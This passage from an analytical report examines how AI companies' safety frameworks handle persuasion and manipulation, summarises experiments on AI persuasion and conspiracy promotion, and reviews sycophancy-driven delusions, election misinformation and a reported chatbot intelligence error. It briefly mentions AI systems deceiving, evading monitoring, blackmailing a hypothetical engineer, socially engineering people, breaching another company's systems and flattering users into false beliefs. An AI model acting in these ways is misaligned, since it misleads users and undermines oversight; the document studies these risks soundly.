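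*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the other ways OpenAI would still address persuasion after dropping the category: the Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave; restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of influence operations. None of these sets a level of persuasiveness at which the company would have to hold back a model.

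The framework also still covers deception that helps an AI system act. OpenAI marked a model's ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction as an area for further research. Its description of this ability includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed" (tricking people into giving access or information). The password case would fit here. As in many alignment threat models, deceiving the clerk matters because of what the agent does afterwards.

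### What a threshold can set in motion

OpenAI's cybersecurity category shows how a threshold can affect what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the framework's Critical level for cyber capabilities. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had met the threshold, the first model to do so, and that it required stronger safeguards.

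If Astra had instead become far better than any person at convincing strangers of falsehoods, OpenAI could still have delayed it, but the April 2025 framework had no persuasion threshold that would have required a delay. In August, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

The same events are a good argument for OpenAI's priorities. A model broke into another company's systems, and cyber capabilities reached the level that had once seemed remote. A framework with room for only a few categories should include cyber capabilities. OpenAI's attention to cyberattacks is therefore hard to criticise, though this doesn't show that persuasion was the right category to leave out.

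### Manipulation returns through regulation

In May 2026 manipulation reappeared in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published the framework to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It uses the European code's four categories of systemic risk: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

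OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets capability tiers for the other three systemic risk categories and estimates their probability and severity, but it sets no tiers for manipulation, and its method for assessing that risk is at an early stage. OpenAI says this is because manipulation is new as a category of systemic risk and because the company believes that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

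The first reason is weak by itself, because OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and publishes three of them anyway. The second reason is better, because an influence operation's success depends on fake accounts, money and an audience, and testing the model alone reveals little about them. An investigator who sees a hundred accounts requesting versions of the same false story has much better evidence. But monitoring starts after the model is in use, and it can only find campaigns on systems OpenAI can observe.

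The document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A false flood forecast could meet that threshold if it led people throughout a valley to stay home. If a chatbot gave 60 people in different towns a fatal answer about medicines over a year, it would be less clear whether that was one incident or 60. Harm from false beliefs can easily be spread out in this way, so a per-incident threshold may miss much of it.

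Some deception by AI systems falls under the risk category of loss of control. OpenAI considers whether a model can deceive and whether it can evade monitoring when setting its tiers for that risk. The category also includes autonomous conduct that would be extortion if a person did it, so it would cover the AI system that blackmails the dam engineer.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A critical capability level is one at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new level covered models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain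 high-stakes contexts. Google described the addition as part of an effort to stay ahead of emerging risks.

The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the category. Google runs "early warning evaluations", and if the results cross an alert threshold, it analyses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. Once a model has reached that level, Google may release it to the public only if it judges that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. It must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft or judge that the existing security is adequate.

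This is a real obligation, but it leaves Google a lot of discretion. When Google judges the remaining risk of misuse, it can consider whether other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. If several freely available models were already very manipulative, Google could conclude that releasing another would add little harm. That may be correct for one release, but if every developer reasons this way, manipulative models could become common without anyone deciding that this was acceptable.

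*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework for giving outsiders a limited role. The framework doesn't specify when Google would consult external experts or what information they would get. Anthropic, by contrast, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Outside review would be especially useful for manipulation, since people can reasonably disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation.

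The April 2026 version also introduced "tracked capability levels", which prompt precautions against significant harm before a model can do severe harm. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation. It set none for manipulation, although it may add more levels later. A model that could cause significant but not severe harm through manipulation would therefore trigger no precautions under this framework.

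Google also classes manipulation only as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors". Its thresholds for misaligned systems concern whether a model could undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research. Neither category might cover a chatbot that learned to mislead its users because its training rewarded convincing answers. No attacker would be using it, and it might have no tendency to resist control.

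### Signs of effort

Published frameworks include little about spending or staff, so there is little evidence of how much effort companies make. One sign that Google DeepMind takes manipulation seriously is the human-participant study it described in March (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers recruited volunteers, measured their attitudes and randomly assigned them to material without AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model not explicitly told to do so. They then measured the volunteers' attitudes again, gave them a chance to act on those attitudes, and told them what the study had been about. This takes far more work than testing a model on a set of written questions. Google DeepMind still called its manipulation threshold "exploratory".

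OpenAI's work on persuasion shows that a company can put effort into a risk without setting a threshold for it. OpenAI investigates influence operations and sits on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops standards for recording where images and other media came from. It has also backed state legislation on the subject in Florida and California. For harms from AI actions, its response to the cyber risk included a training pause, stronger monitoring throughout development and more computing power for studying how its models reason. These activities can't be measured in a common unit, so listing them doesn't show which risk gets more money.

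Effort against plain error is even harder to see, because developers may treat accuracy as a matter of product quality rather than safety. A company could spend more on preventing false answers than on preventing cyberattacks and not mention false answers in its safety framework. Leaving plain error out of a framework is therefore poor evidence that a company ignores it. MIT's researchers planned a later phase of the repository project to examine whether organisations respond to risks in proportion to experts' concerns, which would be a better test than counting categories.

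### Why the thresholds miss plain error

OpenAI and Google both base their thresholds on what a model can do. Google identifies the main routes to severe harm and defines each critical level as the minimum capabilities a model would need. If a model reaches none of the levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable under the framework. Capability thresholds make sense for a model that helps someone build a weapon, because a weaker model would help less.

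The flood chatbot killed people through a mistake that a more capable model would have been less likely to make. It would have passed every test for dangerous persuasion. A threshold triggered by rising capability will therefore tend to miss harm from models' failures. To catch plain error, a company would need a threshold based on use, with measures such as how many people rely on a model for decisions about evacuation or medicine, how often it is wrong, and whether those people have another source.

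The companies can reply that their frameworks cover only the most severe risks. Google has other safety practices for the rest, and OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold in its Preparedness Framework so that the worst dangers would get enough attention. This defence is reasonable for the Preparedness Framework, because a typical wrong answer comes nowhere near causing thousands of deaths. It is weaker for the Frontier Governance Framework, where the threshold is just over 50 deaths. An AI error that drowned 60 residents would exceed that threshold, but the document has no category for it. Its definitions mention accidents only in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

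The table shows which of the three origins of false belief each category covers: model error, people who use AI to deceive, and deception by the AI system itself.

| Framework | Category | What triggers action | Origins of false belief covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Persuasion, now outside the framework | No threshold; usage rules and investigations apply instead | None within the framework |
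| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Undermining safeguards, a research category | Evidence of the ability or tendency in a model that has reached a High or Critical level elsewhere | AI deception, where it weakens safeguards |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026, written for the EU code and California law | Harmful manipulation | No tiers; mainly monitoring after release | People who use AI to deceive |
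| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Loss of control | Three capability tiers, mostly exploratory | AI deception, where it helps a model evade control |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Harmful manipulation | A critical capability level, with an earlier alert threshold | People who use AI to deceive |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Stealth and situational awareness | A tracked capability level | AI deception, where it could undermine human control |

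## How far can AI change what people believe and do?

Google's manipulation threshold depends on how well a model can change people's beliefs and behaviour. Researchers have measured this ability with tens of thousands of volunteers and found that models are good at it. A chat of about ten minutes typically moves people's agreement with a political statement by around ten points on a 100-point scale. But a falsehood does serious harm only if it also reaches people outside an experiment and either many of them or someone powerful acts on it. The evidence that this happens is much weaker.

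### Changing opinions in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements on one of 707 political issues, chatted with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. The average effect was 9.4 points, measured against the final ratings of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

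Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were about the same size but had different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

Of eight ways of instructing the models, telling them to offer facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

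The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 of those claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. They had first compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. But the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage they had tested would move people by 15.9 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong.

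The false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence. If so, a campaign manager who only wanted a persuasive chatbot could end up spreading falsehoods that nobody intended.

Optimising models for persuasion also made them less accurate. When a second model picked whichever reply it predicted would be most convincing, open models became 2.3 points more persuasive, but the accurate share of their claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The same method made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so safeguards on the leading companies' own products can't fully control who has this ability.

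These results are only indirect evidence about false belief. Someone can change their mind about housing policy without coming to believe anything false, even if some of the claims that persuaded them were wrong.

### Against expert persuaders

A ten-point effect would be less worrying if any skilled person could match it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with competitive debaters and people who argue professionally. Volunteers chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human.

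The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They picked the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more. Later, 43 of the debaters had eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still lost to the AI by 4.1 points.

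The models' advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human length and pace, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage might be much smaller on a phone call, where nobody can take in 294 words at once.

Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones.

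When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. This fading doesn't protect people who have to decide at once, as in the flooded town. It does more to limit slow harms, such as declining trust in vaccines, unless people keep hearing the same claims.

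### Planting false beliefs

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about a fifth after they discussed it with a model that argued against it. The effect lasted at least two months. If models persuade by supplying evidence, one might hope they would be better at removing false beliefs than at creating them, because there is more good evidence for the truth.

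In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured how much a chatbot could change 3,996 Americans' belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then chatted with a model that argued for or against it. According to an automated fact-check, about nine in ten of the theories were false. The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

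| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as released | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, refuting the theories did not consistently change belief more than promoting them, although refutation was more likely to change a person's belief by 40 points or more. Unlike the models in the table, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against the theories in most conversations when the researchers told it to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points.

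One participant started out 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. After a conversation in which GPT-4o invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and the participant's confidence dropped to 10%.

Corrections usually left people less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start. But the corrections came immediately, from a model that rebutted the specific falsehoods participants had just heard. People misled by a chatbot at home may never get a correction, or may get one only after acting on the false belief.

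Telling GPT-4o to argue truthfully made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left it about as effective at refuting them. The remaining third of the effect is harder to prevent because a model can imply a false conclusion by choosing true facts and leaving out context. For example, a chatbot could say that a river is falling without mentioning that a dam will release water at midnight. A fact-checker could check every statement in such a conversation and find no errors.

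The participants chose theories they were unsure about, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who are confident of the truth. It does show that current models can create false beliefs when instructed to, and that developers can make this much harder.

### How flattery can strengthen a delusion

A chatbot can also strengthen a false belief without instructions to do so, through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has discovered a new law of physics. He describes it to a chatbot, which praises it. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to praise a good idea as a bad one, and he treats each new round of praise as fresh evidence, so each round doubles his odds. They start at 1 to 9, and after six rounds they are

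$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2^6 = \frac{64}{9} \approx 7.1$$

or about 7 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. After ten rounds he is 99% sure. His arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot would have praised a bad idea too, so the praise told him nothing. As he grows more confident he also makes bolder claims, which gives the chatbot something bolder to agree with.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which a sycophantic chatbot can lead a user into false beliefs even if the user updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Restricting the chatbot to facts reduces the problem in that model but doesn't remove it. That fits the experiments on conspiracy theories, in which true but selective evidence still misled people.

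*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots in real conversations ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. In one, a chatbot compared a user's idea to the kind that becomes worth billions. Some chatbots also dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. The logs come from conversations that went wrong, so they can't show how often people receive the same flattery without being harmed.

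Flattery is probably only part of the cause. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that flattery combines with hallucinations, heavy use and the person's existing vulnerabilities. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot seemed to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. He was having a manic episode brought on by a substance, so we can't know how ill he would have become without the chatbot.

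The best clinical count comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), a search of 215,712 mental health patients' records in one American hospital system, covering December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers found 28 people (0.013%) whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis. The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and seemed to trigger symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. For 17 of the 28, this was their first psychotic episode, which suggests that people may be most vulnerable early in the illness.

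The real number could be higher, because a case appears in the records only if a clinician heard about the chatbot and wrote it down. It could also be lower, because some of these patients might have deteriorated anyway.

OpenAI estimated that in a given week of 2025, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts to roughly 560,000 people. Bergson and colleagues say that their figure converges with this one, but OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms, whatever the cause, while the hospital study counted patients whose symptoms a chatbot seemed to have worsened.

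Campaigners at the Human Line Project have documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling, and *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* mentions at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That conclusion is right, but the mechanism is plausible enough, and the number of users large enough, that it would be unwise to wait for proof before making chatbots less sycophantic.

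### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. They argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

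Only some of these alleged harms, such as reinforced delusions and bad medical advice, come from false beliefs. Helping someone plan a shooting is more like the garden case, in which a poisoner gets accurate information.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reported that the company also said teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productivity. Those figures describe the typical teenager, but the danger of a delusional spiral falls mainly on the few who talk to a chatbot for hours, and they would barely change the average.

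### From belief to action

People often change their minds without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can change what people do, in two studies with 14,779 UK adults. A model tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, which required going to another website and entering a name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

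But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Stronger evidence is that arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the smallest gain in signatures.

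Opinions changed mostly among participants who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. A propagandist may therefore do more damage by getting existing believers to act than by convincing new people.

The immediate effects on donations were also strong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let volunteers donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

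Changes in belief about conspiracy theories did not always bring matching changes in behaviour. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After a conversation that refuted the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 promoted it, that share rose by less than nine points, which could have been due to chance. People may hold back from posting what they privately believe because they worry about their reputation. However, the posts were hypothetical because the researchers didn't want to put more conspiracy theories online.

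A signature or a pound is a small commitment, so none of this shows that AI could get many people to refuse a vaccine or join a riot. The gap between belief and behaviour is less reassuring when harm comes from inaction. The residents of the flooded town, for example, needed no extra motivation to stay at home.

### From one person to many

Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of AI manipulation at scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had given reasons to expect this in 2023, when they argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that falsehoods were already plentiful, and that most people saw few of them because they got their news elsewhere. Making more would do little if nobody wanted them. People who spread misinformation could already make it convincing, often with just an old photograph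 and a false caption. Personalised messages would still have to reach their targets.

The later experiments support them on personalisation, which added less than half a point. They count against the idea that AI adds little to the quality of persuasion, since a chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a static message by the same model. The argument about attention holds up best, because the experimenters paid people to take part. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of an electorate to have a persuasive conversation with AI, and each conversation has the full 12.9-point effect. Average opinion across the electorate would move by

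$$0.02 \times 12.9 \approx 0.26 \text{ points}$$

and by about 0.04 points if only the later 1.9-point effect remained. That could matter in an extremely close contest, but it is nowhere near mass control of opinion.

The same obstacle doesn't apply to ordinary chatbot errors, because people come to the chatbot with questions. According to a Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR).

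Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers seven AI products and 63 close races in the US midterms, with questions taken from popular Google searches. The report drew on research commissioned by a nonprofit. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting had such errors, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

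Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The nonprofit said it had compared this interface with the website and got similar answers.

Other tests, which used different questions and standards, also found problems. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* found that AI tools had improved but still directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time.

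None of these tests measured how many people lost their vote. A rough calculation gives a sense of the possible scale. The Pew figures imply that about 21% of adults search for information with chatbots. If a tenth of them asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, the share of adults who got a misleading answer would be

$$0.21 \times 0.1 \times 0.059 \approx 0.0012$$

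or about 1 in 800. The "tenth" is a guess, and many of these people would have known the right answer, checked it or not planned to vote. Wrong deadlines also hurt supporters of every party, so they would change few results unless one side relied on chatbots much more. They would still cost some people their vote.

NPR also tested whether five chatbots would tell people whom to vote for. All five refused at first, but four gave lists of candidates to a liberal and a conservative test persona after a few prompts. A recommendation isn't a false belief, and Anthropic said that such requests made up only about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in a September sample. The more serious concern for false belief is that campaigns and influence operations are writing material for chatbots to repeat. A propagandist who can't attract an audience could then reach people through a source they already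 use, avoiding much of the attention problem that Simon, Altay and Mercier described.

### Competing messages and decision makers

Most of these experiments let one side speak without a reply from the other. In an election, opponents can use the same models, and some of the effects may cancel out. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that the companies behind the models could then gain influence, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. In an emergency, there may be no time for a competing message.

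Most participants also had only one or a few conversations, while some people talk to a chatbot every day. Repeated conversations might build up an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might learn to discount what the chatbot tells them. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade, and people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn of loops in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output and the range of ideas narrows. They also think AI could greatly improve how people reason, though not by default.

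The largest gap in the evidence is about people in power. The volunteers were members of the public taking online surveys, and none had to make a decision like whether to evacuate a city or launch a missile. A false belief held by one minister or general could do more damage than the same belief held by a million voters. Officials have advisers and rival sources of information, which should make them harder to mislead, but they may also have to decide quickly, and military analysts can be prone to automation bias. Knowledge seems to help a little. More educated participants were slightly harder to persuade about conspiracy theories, and AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

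## Can a false belief produced by AI start or widen a war?

False beliefs among a few officials have helped start and widen wars before. On August 4, 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a North Vietnamese torpedo attack that almost certainly never happened. The commander at the scene cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful and suggested a full evaluation before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that day anyway, and three days later Congress authorised a wider war in Vietnam. In 2003 the US and its allies invaded Iraq partly over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

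Both mistakes happened without AI. AI matters if it makes such false beliefs more common, harder to notice or quicker to act on. The best evidence that it might is an operation the US military reportedly called off at the last moment in spring 2026.

### The Chinese ship

The US was then at war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN, and Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, retold it for a shipping news site. On their account, it went like this:

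1. An analyst at a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons program.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
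4. The military planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and aircraft took off.
5. Just before the operation, officials looked harder at the report, discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped.

This account rests on four unnamed people. In the passages of CNN's text included in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), only two of them described the preparations for boarding, and two mentioned the aircraft. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

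The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN before publication. Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) reports that a defence official later declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operational plans, but said the department was committed to rigorous verification of intelligence. The official neither confirmed nor denied the story. Beijing hadn't commented by September 19. The next day, Chinese state media carried reactions from analysts. One of them said in Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026) that the two countries needed ways to stop technical failures from turning into security crises.

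Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that their letter relied on the public reports, so it doesn't corroborate them. For now the story is a plausible and fairly detailed press account, and its details could change.

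If the account is right, this was a near miss caused by a false belief that came from the chatbot's error. People made every decision, so a rule requiring human approval for military action would have changed nothing.

The second use of AI, putting the chatbot's answer into the usual format, may have done as much damage as the first. A raw chatbot answer is recognizable, and an officer who reads one might ask where it came from. Schuler notes that the formatted answer apparently looked like conventional intelligence. Readers therefore had no reason to apply whatever doubts they had about chatbots.

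### Why an alarm about a rare cargo is usually false

Even a good detection tool produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something very rare. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons. A tool flags 90% of the ships that do and 1% of the ships that don't. (These numbers are invented, and a 1% error rate would be respectable for a chatbot reading scraps of intelligence.)

Take a million ships. A hundred of them carry the parts, and the tool flags 90 of those. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 innocent ships. An officer who picks any flagged ship therefore has 90 chances in 10,089 of finding the parts. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

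$$P(\text{parts} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0089$$

That is less than 1%. The flag is evidence, since it makes the parts about 90 times as likely as before, but the chance was so tiny to begin with that it is still small. People tend to miss this because they mistake the share of guilty ships that get flagged, which is 90%, for the share of flagged ships that are guilty.

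The result depends heavily on why the analyst was looking at the ship. If the analyst already had good reasons, such as a suspicious route or a known smuggler among its owners, the starting chance might be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The same flag would then raise the chance to about 48%. CNN didn't report why the analyst asked about this ship, so nobody outside the military can say how surprising the error was.

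A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. If an unrelated source with the same error rates also points to the parts, the chance rises from 0.9% to about 45%, and a third such source would raise it to nearly 99%. Passing the first finding through AI again to write it up adds no evidence, so the chance stays at 0.9%. It also stays there if ten officers read the report and each repeats it, although ten briefings that mention nuclear components may feel like ten sources to a commander.

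The military still shouldn't have ignored the alarm. A 1% chance of catching nuclear smuggling justifies an hour of an expert's time, and perhaps following the ship, but not sending armed personnel onto a Chinese vessel in the middle of a war.

### Would a boarding have led to war?

The US has acted on false beliefs about China before without starting a war. In 1993, American officials were convinced that the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none on board. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. Planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because their databases still had the embassy at its old address. Both episodes caused lasting anger in China.

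These precedents make "almost started a war" look too strong. For a boarding to become a war, someone would have to shoot or retaliate, and both governments would then have to keep escalating after learning that the cargo was harmless. On the other hand, the *Yinhe* inspection was negotiated, whereas the 2026 plan involved an armed boarding. China is also far stronger now than in the 1990s, and the US was already fighting in the region.

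A chain of invented numbers helps to show where the danger lies. Suppose AI causes one alarm like this every year. One in ten leads to an armed boarding, one in 100 boardings leads to war between the two countries, and one in ten such wars becomes a full nuclear exchange:

$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

This gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of nuclear war each year, ten times the figure in the earlier toy comparison of the two pathways. If such alarms came only once a decade, the two figures would match. Nobody can measure the last two steps, because the US and China have not fought each other since the Korean War. But a military could count its alarms and record how many it catches, and those two numbers affect the result just as much.

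### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Older automated systems have also convinced people, or nearly convinced them, that a nuclear attack had begun. These systems weren't AI in the modern sense, but as in the ship case, they gave a wrong answer and people had to decide whether to believe it.

On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had let data for a simulated attack run on the live warning system. Officers checked the display against satellite and radar data and determined in about six minutes that there were no missiles. By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

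On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, followed by four more. Its sensors had actually detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real, because a missile from the US would arrive in about half an hour. He reported a false alarm. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radar showed no missiles, but any missiles would still have been too far away for it to detect. Petrov was far from certain he was right until the time for impact had passed.

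| Case | What produced the false belief | Who doubted it | Time to find out | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warning system, 1979 | Simulated attack data on a live system | Officers on duty | About six minutes | Satellites and radars that showed no attack |
| Soviet warning system, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Stanislav Petrov | Minutes to report, under half an hour to impact | An implausibly small attack, distrust of a new machine, and finally the absence of missiles |
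| Chinese ship, 2026 (as reported) | A chatbot's reading of intelligence about the cargo | Officials who re-examined the report | Unknown, but until just before the boarding | Tracing the finding back to the chatbot |

The ship case looks less dangerous than the other two in one respect, because no missiles were reported to be on their way and waiting another day would have carried little risk. But the operators who saw the 1979 and 1983 alarms knew they were looking at a machine's output, and that knowledge was half of Petrov's reason for doubting his.

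### Which checks AI weakens and which it could improve

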